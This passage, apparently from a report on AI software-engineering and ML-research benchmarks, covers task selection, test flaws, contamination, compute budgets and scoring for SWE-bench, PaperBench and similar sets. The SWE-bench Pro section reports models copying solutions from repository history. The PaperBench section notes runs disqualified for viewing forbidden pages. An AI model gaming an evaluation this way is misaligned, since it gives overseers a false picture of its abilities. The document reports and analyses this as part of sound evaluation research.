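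Finding the code that needed changing was a serious obstacle in 2023. The models in the original tests had no tools, and a search program chose which files to show them. When limited to 27,000 tokens, the search missed every file that needed editing in almost half the tasks. The best model tested this way, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. By February 2026, agents that could explore the repository and run code had reached 80.9% on the Verified set.

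### Machine learning repositories

Scikit-learn is the only machine learning library among the 12 repositories in SWE-bench. Of its 15,159 pull requests, 1,169 were merged, resolved an issue and changed tests. Of those, 229 became tasks, which make up 10% of the benchmark. In SWE-bench Verified, 32 of the 500 tasks come from scikit-learn and 231 from Django.

Programmers use scikit-learn for established methods such as regression and decision trees, usually on one machine without a GPU. An agent that repairs it needs some knowledge of statistics and has to work within 361,000 lines of code, but doesn't have to train a large neural network or split a model across GPUs.

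If a benchmark builder applied the same rules to a training framework such as Megatron-LM, the benchmark could exclude much of the distributed work. Some tests in these frameworks need several GPUs. On a machine with fewer, the test software typically skips them both before and after the change, so no test goes from failing to passing. This can happen even when a test needs little compute. For example, two GPUs would be enough to reproduce the attention error described earlier.

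Several newer benchmarks focus on speed, which SWE-bench's rules mostly exclude. GSO, released in 2025 by researchers at Berkeley, has 102 tasks from ten repositories, including Hugging Face's Transformers library. Its builders searched the repositories' histories for changes that made the code faster and kept those with a clear, measurable improvement. An agent succeeds if its code still gives correct results and achieves at least 95% of the original developer's speedup. If the developer cut a job from 10 seconds to 4, the agent would have to finish it in about 4.2. At launch, the best agents succeeded on fewer than 5% of the tasks. The tasks run on ordinary processors, so GSO doesn't test GPU work, even though it includes machine learning code.

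ISO-Bench (2026) is closer to what AI companies do. Its 54 tasks come from merged pull requests that measurably improved performance in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models. The agent receives the code and a description of a bottleneck, which it has to remove. Measuring the result requires running a language model on a suitable GPU.

KernelBench, released by Stanford researchers in 2025, takes a different approach. It doesn't use pull requests. The model receives one of 250 PyTorch programs, ranging from a single operation to a complete neural network, and has to write faster GPU code that gives the same output. The score is

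fast_p = (number of tasks with correct code and a speedup above p) / N,

where N is the number of tasks. With p = 1, it counts correct programs that run faster than the original, and with p = 2, those that run more than twice as fast. Its builders used a single L40S, a data-centre GPU, for their main tests. At launch, the best models matched the speed of ordinary PyTorch in fewer than 20% of tasks.

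Frontier AI work includes writing kernels and speeding up serving, so these benchmarks are more relevant to it than fixes to Django. But in these tasks, as with METR's backtester, someone has already found the slow code and decided it was worth improving.

### Flaws in the Verified tasks

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the audited tasks were extremely difficult or impossible to solve because of flaws in their tests or descriptions.

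In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required a particular way of writing the solution. In one task, the agent has to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code so that the diagrams show the types of variables. The tests import a function named get_annotation, which the original programmer added but the task description doesn't mention. An agent that solved the problem with a function of any other name would fail the tests. SWE-bench's rule against tests that use new names should have excluded this task but apparently didn't.

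In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour the description didn't mention. In the SymPy task, for example, the original pull request resolved three issues with the equation-solving function, and its tests cover all three, but the task description includes only the one about the missing zero. Models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, which are more likely to be faulty than the rest. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full set. The true share could be higher, since the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. Even 16.4% is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

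An agent that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, lists a score of 95.0% that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5. If that score covers the original 500 tasks and tests, the model passed at least 57 of the 82. It may have guessed what the tests required from conventions in the surrounding code, or its training data may have included the solutions.

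OpenAI found evidence of contamination in earlier models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't explicitly call for, and the model's reasoning included the possibility that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies about the benchmark, and all three reproduced the reference patch or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Jimenez and colleagues had checked for contamination in 2023 by comparing models' performance on older and newer issues. Most models did about equally well on both, but they solved fewer than 5% of the tasks, so the check could not have detected much.

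### SWE-bench Pro and its audit

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro* at Scale AI to correct several of these weaknesses. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories in several programming languages. They excluded tasks that needed edits of ten lines or fewer, after finding that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified needed changes to only one or two lines. The reference patches in Pro average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files.

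They also relaxed the rule about linked issues. They started from consecutive commits and had people write each task description from any messages and discussions available, so they could include work that had no GitHub issue. They still required a test that went from failing to passing, which excluded most refactors and untested changes.

To avoid narrow tests, the writers added a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of functions the tests would call. The agent therefore starts with more information than an engineer normally would. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks can be underspecified and that a version without the requirements might be worth studying.

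OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro when it abandoned SWE-bench Verified, then audited Pro later in 2026. By then the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public set). Experienced engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

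Some flaws make tasks unfairly hard. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task whose description specified one space but whose hidden test required two. Other flaws make tasks too easy, because the tests check so little that an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Removing the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower an agent's score.

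OpenAI attributes the problems to the original purpose of the issues and pull requests, which was to help people work together, often through long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. An issue could be vague because its readers could ask questions. The tests had to confirm one particular change, not recognise every other correct solution. The tests for SymPy's function served their purpose well because the programmer who fixed it knew that they covered three issues.

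This explains many of the flaws, but benchmark builders introduced others. The SymPy pull request named all three issues it resolved, but the task made from it included only one. Many faults also remain in Pro, so human rewriting has been less effective than Deng and colleagues hoped.

Failures on these tasks can understate an agent's ability, since an engineer at a company could ask a colleague which behaviour was wanted. Neither benchmark tests whether an agent knows when to ask. METR found that maintainers would reject many patches that pass the tests, so passing can also overstate ability.

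Scale AI has responded with a second version. Morph reports that it appeared on September 22, 2026, with 642 validated public tasks.

### Private company code

To reduce contamination, Deng and colleagues chose repositories with licences such as the GPL for the public tasks and another 858 that they keep secret. These licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code, and Deng and colleagues reasoned that companies would avoid training on such code. Outsiders can't check whether companies did avoid it, but OpenAI found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete reference patch.

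For the other 276 tasks, Scale AI bought the private repositories of 18 early-stage startups. It publishes the scores but not the code. The solutions to these tasks were never on public GitHub, the usual source for such benchmarks.

The table compares scores on the two sets. The 2025 scores and the newer public scores come from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. The newer private scores are Scale's figures as copied by Morph. Each of the four newer models used the same agent software on both sets.

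| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |

Other pairs of published scores can be misleading. Scale later reran GPT-5 on the public tasks with up to 250 turns and no cost limit, and now lists it at 41.8% with high reasoning effort. Much of the 27-point gap between this score and the old private score of 14.9% comes from the larger budget and other settings, rather than the move from public to private tasks.

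The drops in the table average 9 points. Contamination may be part of the reason. Another possible cause is that the repository copies given to agents included the project's later history. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed Pro from its coding index in June 2026 after finding that some models had copied solutions from this history. Morph cites a user's report that Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 21 of 100 Pro tasks. Scale hasn't said which version of the agent software produced each score, so the size of the effect is unknown.

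The private tasks may also simply be harder. Scale found that some repositories had success rates below 10% for every model, while certain models exceeded 50% on others. With only 11 public and 18 private repositories, the choice of projects matters a great deal. Suppose that an agent's success rate varies between repositories with a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of the difference between the two averages would then be

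√(15²/11 + 15²/18) ≈ 5.7 points,

so a gap of 10 points could arise without any contamination. Six models showing a drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all attempted the same two sets of tasks.

Startup code also differs from frontier AI work in subject and scale. Pro's repositories contain consumer apps, business software and developer tools. The private ones come only from companies willing to sell their code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a similar benchmark that uses code licensed from established products, with tasks in areas such as billing and taxes. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code had the best result, 38.8%, but the benchmark has only ten tasks.

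The same method would work on an AI company's own repositories, and OpenAI has built tasks from its internal pull requests. Under SWE-bench's rules, such a benchmark would still leave out untested changes, abandoned experiments and most work that needs a cluster.

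## Expert-written tasks sized to fit hours and GPUs from 2024

Evaluators who write tasks from scratch don't need an existing pull request, and can set any task they think is realistic as long as they can score it. A new task also has no published solution when it first appears. Evaluators can pay experts to attempt it with the same time and compute as the agents, whereas Kaggle's human teams often had weeks and used older tools.

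Benchmarks of expert-written tasks tend to be small, because good tasks take a long time to write and experts are expensive. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) estimate that each of the eight tasks in *TasteVal*, their benchmark of research judgement, took 30 hours to design and build. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, mostly salary. If each of the 24 experts made one attempt, the total was about $219,000.

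### Comparisons with paid experts

In November 2024, METR released RE-Bench, a set of seven environments that each pose a machine learning research problem and give the agent a score it can check as it works. Experts spent eight hours on each attempt, using one to six H100 GPUs. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists RE-Bench among the sources of METR's time horizons. These estimate how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need.

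Agents have little room left to improve their success rate on RE-Bench. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* compiles METR's run logs, which reduce each attempt to a success or a failure. OpenAI's o1 succeeded in 6.6% of attempts, GPT-5 in 38.2%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 62.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 97.4%. The last figure would match 38 successes in 39 attempts.

TasteVal tests whether a model can choose good experiments and interpret the results. Jaffe and Sherburn, who both worked on MLE-bench, designed its tasks so that the best possible score is far above what experts achieve. The tested model, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, which always runs on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 and reports back. The Researcher can use 40 hours of GPU time within a 120-hour limit. At least two experts attempted each task through the same Coder,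 without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt became the baseline.

The main result is a compute multiplier, the GPU time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, which is like matching an expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. Multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025. Final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months, so recent models have improved much more in speed than in final quality.

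Agents and experts had equal GPU time, but an Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282, about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that agents could do considerably better with the same budget as the experts.

### Training a model in ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) has agents post-train a small language model. The agent receives one of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and must improve its score on one of seven tests. The tests cover mathematics, science, coding, calling software functions, writing and health advice. The agent has ten hours on one H100 and internet access, but no starter code or training data. It may not train on the test questions or submit a different model.

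The time limit affected one attempt by Claude Opus 4.5 to improve Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The agent started training on about 203,000 examples, but the command timed out after nearly six hours, with training 38% complete and another nine hours needed. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and reached 28.7%. A last run with 30,000 examples reached 37.3%, up from zero at the start. An engineer at a company might have let the first run finish overnight or asked for more GPUs.

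The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, had a weighted average score of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had post-trained. When the prompt included worked examples, the unmodified base models scored 18.1%, so much of the agents' improvement may have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% relatively easily this way.

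Agents have since passed that level with the same budget. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and 39.0% for its own system, which runs on GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7% in Claude Code. The system first chooses possible methods from a library of more than 300 papers, then changes one part of the training at a time. Its lead suggests that poor planning, as well as the ten-hour limit, had held agents back.

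The 51.1% comes from the developers' own post-training, which took thousands of GPU-hours and had to produce models that were good at many things, so it doesn't estimate what an expert could do in ten hours on one GPU. The agents could concentrate on a single test. In function calling, one agent raised Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Without timed attempts by people, no one can tell how much of the remaining 12-point gap comes from skill and how much from compute or the difference in aims.

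Rank and colleagues also varied the time limit. After one hour, agents averaged 10–12%. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving until the tenth hour. With a 20-hour limit, agents often stopped well before the tenth hour, so Rank and colleagues abandoned the experiment. A longer limit would probably have changed little for those agents, but it may matter more for newer ones. In TasteVal, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's attempts improved after the thirtieth GPU-hour, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

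### Problems from researchers' own work

For *AutoLab*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked senior researchers and engineers to contribute problems they had encountered. Each of the 36 tasks starts with a program that works but could be much better, and the agent has 2 to 12 hours to improve it on a CPU or one GPU. Seven tasks involve developing models and four involve GPU kernels. The other 25 are algorithmic puzzles and general programming problems, such as speeding up sorting or compression.

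For tasks about speed, the score is

s = ½ · log(m_B / m) / log(m_B / m_R),

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where m is the running time of the agent's program, m_B that of the starting program and m_R that of a reference solution written by a person. Matching the reference earns 0.5. In one task, the starting program took 750 milliseconds to calculate attention and the reference took 100. Claude Opus 4.6 got the time down to 18 milliseconds, which gives a score of about 0.93. Its average over all 36 tasks was 0.68, well ahead of the next model's 0.50.

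The 11 main models scored zero in 302 of their 1,188 attempts. Some agents gave up after a few tries, and others ran out of time without submitting anything. Managing limited time is a useful skill, but a strict limit of a few hours may penalise an agent for a mistake that a company could fix by giving the agent another day. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested seven models, five of them newer, on these tasks under the same time limits.

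*Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) draws its tasks even more from personal experience. Its benchmark, AARRI-Bench, released in June 2026, has 82 tasks written by researchers ranging from undergraduate interns to senior PhD students, who looked for work that people find easy and agents get wrong. In one task, the agent reviews a manuscript, and only Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code detected that the experimental results all end in the same digits, which suggests they were made up.

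The best combination of model and software succeeded on 68.3% of the tasks. This is a poor estimate of an agent's success rate on an intern's ordinary work, because the writers chose problems that had given agents trouble. Some instructions also reveal much of the answer. In one task rated hard, a supervisor wants to report only the one significant result out of 12 experiments. The agent should object that testing 12 hypotheses requires a stricter threshold, but the instructions already mention this and give the threshold, 0.0042.

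Almost all AARRI-Bench evaluations finish in under ten minutes, unlike the usual tasks that need hours and GPUs, but the benchmark shows how a short task can deal with a longer project. One task is to decide, from the logs of five finished attempts to tune a text classifier, whether the team should continue or try something else. A similar task about a much larger run could use Marin's public logs.

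### What fits within the budget

An H100 can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second when training runs well, roughly 40% of its theoretical peak. The largest RE-Bench budget, six H100s for eight hours, therefore supplies

6 × 8 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 7 × 10^19 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3, almost seven million times as much. The table makes the same comparison for the other benchmarks and for *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which gives agents an unusually large budget to improve on 25 published scientific models. The H200s it uses have more memory than H100s but about the same peak speed.

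| Benchmark | Largest budget per attempt | FLOP | Grok-3's training compute divided by this |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench | One H100 for 10 hours | 1.4 × 10^19 | 32 million |
| AutoLab | One H100 for 12 hours | 1.7 × 10^19 | 27 million |
| TasteVal | One H100 for 40 hours | 5.8 × 10^19 | 8 million |
| RE-Bench | Six H100s for 8 hours | 6.9 × 10^19 | 7 million |
| *Automating ML for Science* | Eight H200s for 12 hours | 1.4 × 10^20 | 3 million |

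These ratios exaggerate the difference between benchmark tasks and daily work at a company, because most experiments in a lab are also far smaller than the final run. Companies seldom disclose the size of a typical experiment, so any figure is a guess. OpenAI's trial runs for predicting GPT-4's final loss used at most a ten-thousandth of the model's training compute. The same fraction of Grok-3's compute would be 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take RE-Bench's six H100s more than seven months. An experiment with a millionth of Grok-3's compute would still need nearly seven times the RE-Bench compute budget, which must cover every run in an attempt, including failed ones.

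The caps are realistic for plenty of frontier AI work, since engineers can debug new code on one GPU or test a kernel in seconds. They matter more when a result depends on scale. In the earlier invented example, method B overtook method A only at about 130 times the largest RE-Bench budget, so an agent minimising the loss within the RE-Bench budget would be right to choose A.

The caps also limit which tasks builders can write, because an attempt has to produce measurable progress before time runs out. Jaffe and Sherburn accept a task only if an expert can far exceed a weak baseline within 40 hours on one H100. Xu and colleagues say they designed some of their training tasks around small models and short runs so that agents could improve their work over several rounds. A builder who follows such rules can't ask an agent to oversee a run for three weeks, or to choose a data mix whose effects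 appear only late in training.

Hardware failures are also too rare to matter in these benchmarks. At Llama 3's rate of one unexpected interruption per 51,000 GPU-hours, an agent using six GPUs for eight hours would be interrupted about once in 1,060 attempts. Benchmark builders could cause failures deliberately, but only kinds they already understand.

Scoring can take more compute than the agent's own work. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) gives agents five hours on each task. One of its tasks allows 15 GPU-hours for experiments and 364 for scoring the agent's submissions. Most benchmark builders can't run many tasks that take this much compute to score. TasteVal's tasks typically take less than ten minutes to score.

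A short budget may also discourage new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn used a language model to sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. It classified many as combinations of known methods and some as modifications, but none as having a newly invented component. It found no invented components in the experts' submissions either, of which 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one. The models' lack of inventions is therefore weak evidence that they can't invent. Adapting something that already works is probably the sensible choice for anyone with 40 GPU-hours and a score to raise.

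A visible score also makes the work easier. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the metric and the validation data, so the models had to devise their own measures of progress. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Claude Opus 4.5, though with so few tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The experts could see the score, so the lower figures may also understate how well the models would compare with experts who couldn't.

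### Who writes the tasks

Expert-written tasks are not sampled from an existing population. TasteVal calculates its confidence interval as if its eight tasks were drawn at random from a larger set, but that set consists of tasks the same two authors might have written. The interval therefore can't show whether other authors would have thought of different problems.

Asking contributors for problems they have faced makes tasks more realistic, but it doesn't make them representative. People may remember the problems they solved better than those they gave up on, and a self-contained problem is easier to turn into a task than one that involved three teams. AutoLab's reviewers then rejected or revised tasks whose scores varied too much between runs. Most of the paper's authors are at universities, and some are at companies including NVIDIA and Google, so they probably have limited experience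 of work inside frontier AI companies.

TasteVal had closer links to those companies. Its 24 experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn require every task to be representative of frontier AI work, but they keep the tasks secret to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't check whether the tasks meet this requirement. They acknowledge that one H100 is far below the scale of frontier development and that their tasks don't require coordination with other agents. Outsiders can inspect AutoLab and AARRI-Bench, which are public, but future models may train on them.

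Confidentiality probably restricts what people from the companies can contribute. An engineer who has left a lab can use general knowledge, such as how to tell a real improvement from noise, but usually can't build a task around an unpublished training method or a copy of the lab's code. Current employees may need permission even for less sensitive tasks. The effect is hard to measure because the benchmark doesn't show which ideas people had to keep secret. Companies can avoid the problem by writing tasks for their own use, and Anthropic has made one from its own training code.

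## Published papers as benchmark tasks from 2024

A published paper supplies a research question, a method and a measured result, which make up most of a benchmark task. If a paper presents a way to train an image classifier on very few examples, a benchmark builder could ask an agent to rerun the paper's code and report the accuracy, rebuild the code from the paper's text, or find a more accurate method.

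In CORE-Bench, which researchers at Princeton released in 2024, an agent reruns the code from a published paper and answers questions about the output. In the hardest version, the agent also has to work out how to install everything the code needs. *AstaBench* (2025), a larger suite of research benchmarks, includes that version. CORE-Bench's 270 tasks come from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The papers are from Code Ocean, a website where authors upload code together with the software it needs, so CORE-Bench avoids most of the broken repositories described earlier.

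Rebuilding a paper's results from scratch takes far more work than rerunning its code. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) lists a budget of two hours and about $4 per task for CORE-Bench, which uses existing code, and 12 hours and about $466 for PaperBench, the best-known benchmark that requires rebuilding.

### How PaperBench selected its papers

OpenAI released *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) in April 2025. *PaperBench* uses 20 papers, selected by applying eight rules to the Spotlights and Orals from the ICML 2024 conference.

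| Rule | Papers that drop out |
|---|---|
| The authors are likely to be able to collaborate | Those with at least 75% of authors at commercial labs or in countries where this seemed unlikely |
| A substantial experiment supports at least one contribution | Theory and position papers |
| The main contribution isn't software | New frameworks and libraries |
| The experiments run on one machine | Training across several machines |
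| The experiments don't depend on closed models | Studies of models such as GPT-4 and Claude |
| The experiments need no new human data | Studies in which people label data or take part |
| The text gives enough detail | Papers too vague to replicate |
| Everything else the work needs is easy to obtain | Work that relies on unstable online services |

GPT-4o applied the rules first, and the researchers then read a random selection of the remaining papers. They asked 42 authors for help, and 20 agreed. They don't say how many papers each rule removed.

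The collaboration rule was practical because an author of each paper had to help write its grading criteria. But it excludes papers written mostly inside companies, which are the published papers closest to frontier AI work. A paper with some company authors could still qualify. The one-machine rule excludes most distributed training. ICML classed only four of the 20 selected papers under large language models. The others cover subjects such as reinforcement learning, statistical inference and neural networks that solve physics equations. One grading criterion is whether the agent has fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

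### Grading a replication

The agent receives the paper and a list of clarifications from its authors. It has to write a repository containing a script that reproduces the results. It may search the web but may not look at the authors' code or anyone else's replication. Starace and colleagues checked the logs of 646 runs for forbidden pages and disqualified ten.

After the agent finishes, the evaluators run its script on a clean machine with one A10 GPU, so that results the agent merely typed into a file don't count. The script may run for up to 12 hours, but the agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that few contained all of a paper's experiments.

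A rubric then breaks each paper's contributions into smaller and smaller parts. Two engineers drafted each rubric and revised it with one of the paper's authors over several weeks. The smallest parts are pass-or-fail items that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. In a paper on reinforcement learning, for example, one item is whether the code sorts rewards into 32 bins in the way the paper describes. Each larger part gets the weighted average of the scores below it:

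S = Σ w s / Σ w,

where s is the score of a smaller part and w its weight. Suppose that a rubric gives a weight of 1 to setting up the data, 3 to implementing the methods and 2 to matching the results. An agent that sets up the data, implements half of the methods and matches no results scores (1 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 6 = 42%. The weights here are invented, but the real rubrics also give credit for partial progress. A score of 42% therefore doesn't mean that the agent replicated 42% of the findings.

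The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items. Summed across papers, 3,674 items (44%) are about whether the code looks right, 4,076 (49%) about whether it ran, and 566 (7%) about whether the results match. The items about results may carry more weight than their number suggests. Every paper counts equally in the final score, although the paper on physics equations has 1,963 items and another has only 69.

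Grading one submission by hand took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used a language model, o3-mini, to grade submissions at about $66 each. They compared its grades with human grades on partial replications of five papers. The model agreed with the human graders on 83% of items and had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of the model's passes that were correct with the share of true passes it found.

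If the judge's 17% error rate applied equally to items that deserved a pass and items that deserved a fail, its errors would cancel out only when about half the items deserved a pass. A submission that met 20% of equally weighted items would score 0.2 × 0.83 + 0.8 × 0.17 = 30%, and a perfect one would score 83%. The judge's real errors may follow a different pattern, but scores near either end of the scale are the least trustworthy.

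### Scores for agents and people

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in the main tests at launch, at 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2% in those tests and 24.4% when run with software that kept it from stopping early. These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what agents could do by late 2026.

Eight machine learning PhD students and graduates attempted four of the papers, with three attempts at each. They worked part-time over four weeks, each with one GPU, and could use AI assistants. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The comparison favours the people somewhat, because it uses the best of three human attempts but the average of o1's runs. At first o1 was ahead, but it made little progress after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about 24 hours.

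In PaperBench, even skilled researchers who had chosen papers they felt confident about got less than halfway through replicating them in about a working week. This is partly because a paper leaves out much of what its authors knew, which is also why PaperBench needs a list of clarifications. Replicating a paper from its text alone is therefore more like reproducing a competitor's method after reading about it than like working on a company's own code.

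### From candidate papers to tasks

In the remaining benchmarks, agents have to improve on a result, so the tasks also test whether an agent can come up with ideas. Kaggle competitions do this too, but these problems come from research. The benchmarks differ in how much the agent is given to start with.

Garikaparthi and colleagues remove the paper's own method from its repository and keep the data, the older methods it was compared with and the evaluation code. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach with research on language models. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) gives the agent the complete repository and requires it to beat the paper's reported score. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) provides a well-known older method as the starting point. AIRS-Bench provides no starting code. According to *AI Research Preference Models* (2026),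 each of its tasks consists of a problem, a dataset, a metric and the best published score.

| Benchmark | Stage of selection | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchGym | Award-level papers from four conferences in 2025 | 1,387 papers |
| | Experimental work with public code and data that needs at most 24 GB of GPU memory | 90 papers |
| | Objective grading, room for new ideas and a realistic running time | 5 tasks |
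| DeltaML-Bench | Papers since January 2024 with public files and a clear metric | About 380 candidates |
| | Code that a worker can set up in 15–20 minutes and train on one GPU in under 24 hours | 48 tasks |
| InnovatorBench | Results that annotators can reproduce and agents can improve on within two days, using common models | 20 tasks |
| AIRS-Bench | State-of-the-art papers with a dataset, a metric and a best score | 20 tasks |
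| FML-bench | Public research code in which one test of an idea takes at most 40 minutes on one GPU | 18 tasks |

ResearchGym excluded 1,297 papers, or 94%, under its rules about experiments, code, data and memory. GPT-5 extracted the relevant facts from each paper, and people checked 100 of its extractions. People then removed 85 of the remaining 90 papers, partly to keep the tasks varied. The last five, or one in 277 of the original papers, became tasks.

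DeltaML-Bench's candidates came from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to their code and results. Workers followed each repository's instructions and discarded it if a module was missing, the data was inaccessible or training didn't start. This removed about 87% of the candidates. Moukpe and colleagues present the surviving repositories as authentic and imperfect. The repositories do vary in structure and software, but the screening limit of 15 to 20 minutes was strict compared with the four hours that Chu and colleagues allowed.

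These benchmarks are small because each task takes a lot of work to prepare. InnovatorBench's annotators needed three days to two weeks per task. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to rediscover published findings, is among the largest with 40 tasks, and it counts 7 to 23 in earlier benchmarks of this type. A 50% success rate on 20 randomly drawn tasks would have a standard error of 11 percentage points.

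### How the filters compound

If three rules each keep 40% of papers and work independently, only 6.4% remain, about the same share as survived ResearchGym's first stage. None of the three would look especially strict on its own. In practice, papers that fail one rule often fail the others as well. The table shows, with invented numbers, what this can do to a small group of papers.

| Stage | Small-scale papers | Large-scale papers | Large-scale share |
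|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Public code (60% and 30% pass) | 540 | 30 | 5.3% |
| Public data (80% and 40% pass) | 432 | 12 | 2.7% |
| Runs on one GPU (50% and 5% pass) | 216 | 0.6 | 0.3% |

Even if a benchmark builder could afford more GPUs and dropped the last rule, only 2.7% of the papers in the sample would be large-scale. The direction of these pass rates is realistic, because the companies that run the largest experiments often withhold their training code.

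ResearchGym's limit of 24 GB of memory is strict even by university standards, since the median foundation-model paper in Hao and colleagues' study used four GPUs. Standard training takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which covers the parameter and the values needed to update it, so 24 GB allows at most about 1.5 billion parameters. Researchers can fine-tune somewhat larger models by training only a small set of added parameters, but they can't pre-train a large model this way.

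### Topics and budgets that survive

The five papers in ResearchGym cover splitting materials-science text into tokens, matching images to captions, explaining predictions about time series, learning new image categories without forgetting old ones, and reusing past experience in reinforcement learning. None is about pre-training a general-purpose language model, running one efficiently, or training across many machines.

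DeltaML-Bench has 23 tasks in computer vision, nine with tables and other data, eight with time series and seven with graphs or molecules. Only one task, summarizing news articles, involves language. This mix matters because success rates differ between fields. With six hours per attempt, the best agent using GPT-5 improved on the published result in 58% of attempts in the "tabular and other" group, but only 18% in the graph group.

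Zou and colleagues chose eight basic problems for the first version of their benchmark, including fairness, privacy and learning from little data. They required the starting method to finish training and testing within two hours, and many of the datasets are small classics such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The expanded version of May 2026 covers ten subjects and limits each test to 40 minutes, so an agent in Zou and colleagues' experiments can try 100 ideas within a few days. The short limit is useful for studying how agents search, but it rules out long training runs.

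InnovatorBench is much closer to frontier AI work. Its tasks include filtering training data, creating new data, designing rewards for reinforcement learning and building software around a language model. In one task, the agent has to keep a language model from settling too early on one way of answering during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Companies face similar problems in post-training.

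The budget is also larger. In 17 of the 20 tasks, the agent can use at least eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, often for 48 hours. One task allows 16 such GPUs for 48 hours. If they are as fast as H100s, this supplies

16 × 48 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP,

eight times the largest budget among the benchmarks compared earlier. Grok-3's estimated training compute was still about 400,000 times as much. Where the task list names the model to train, it has 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

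Wu and colleagues say that InnovatorBench's 20 tasks come from 14 papers, but their task list has 15 titles. At least nine of the 15 share an author with InnovatorBench, and these nine supply 13 of the tasks. Familiarity with the code probably helped the annotators reproduce the results and spot unfair tasks. But the overlap means that InnovatorBench reflects the interests of one network of researchers, centred on Shanghai Jiao Tong University, more than it reflects language model research as a whole.

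### What agents did with the tasks

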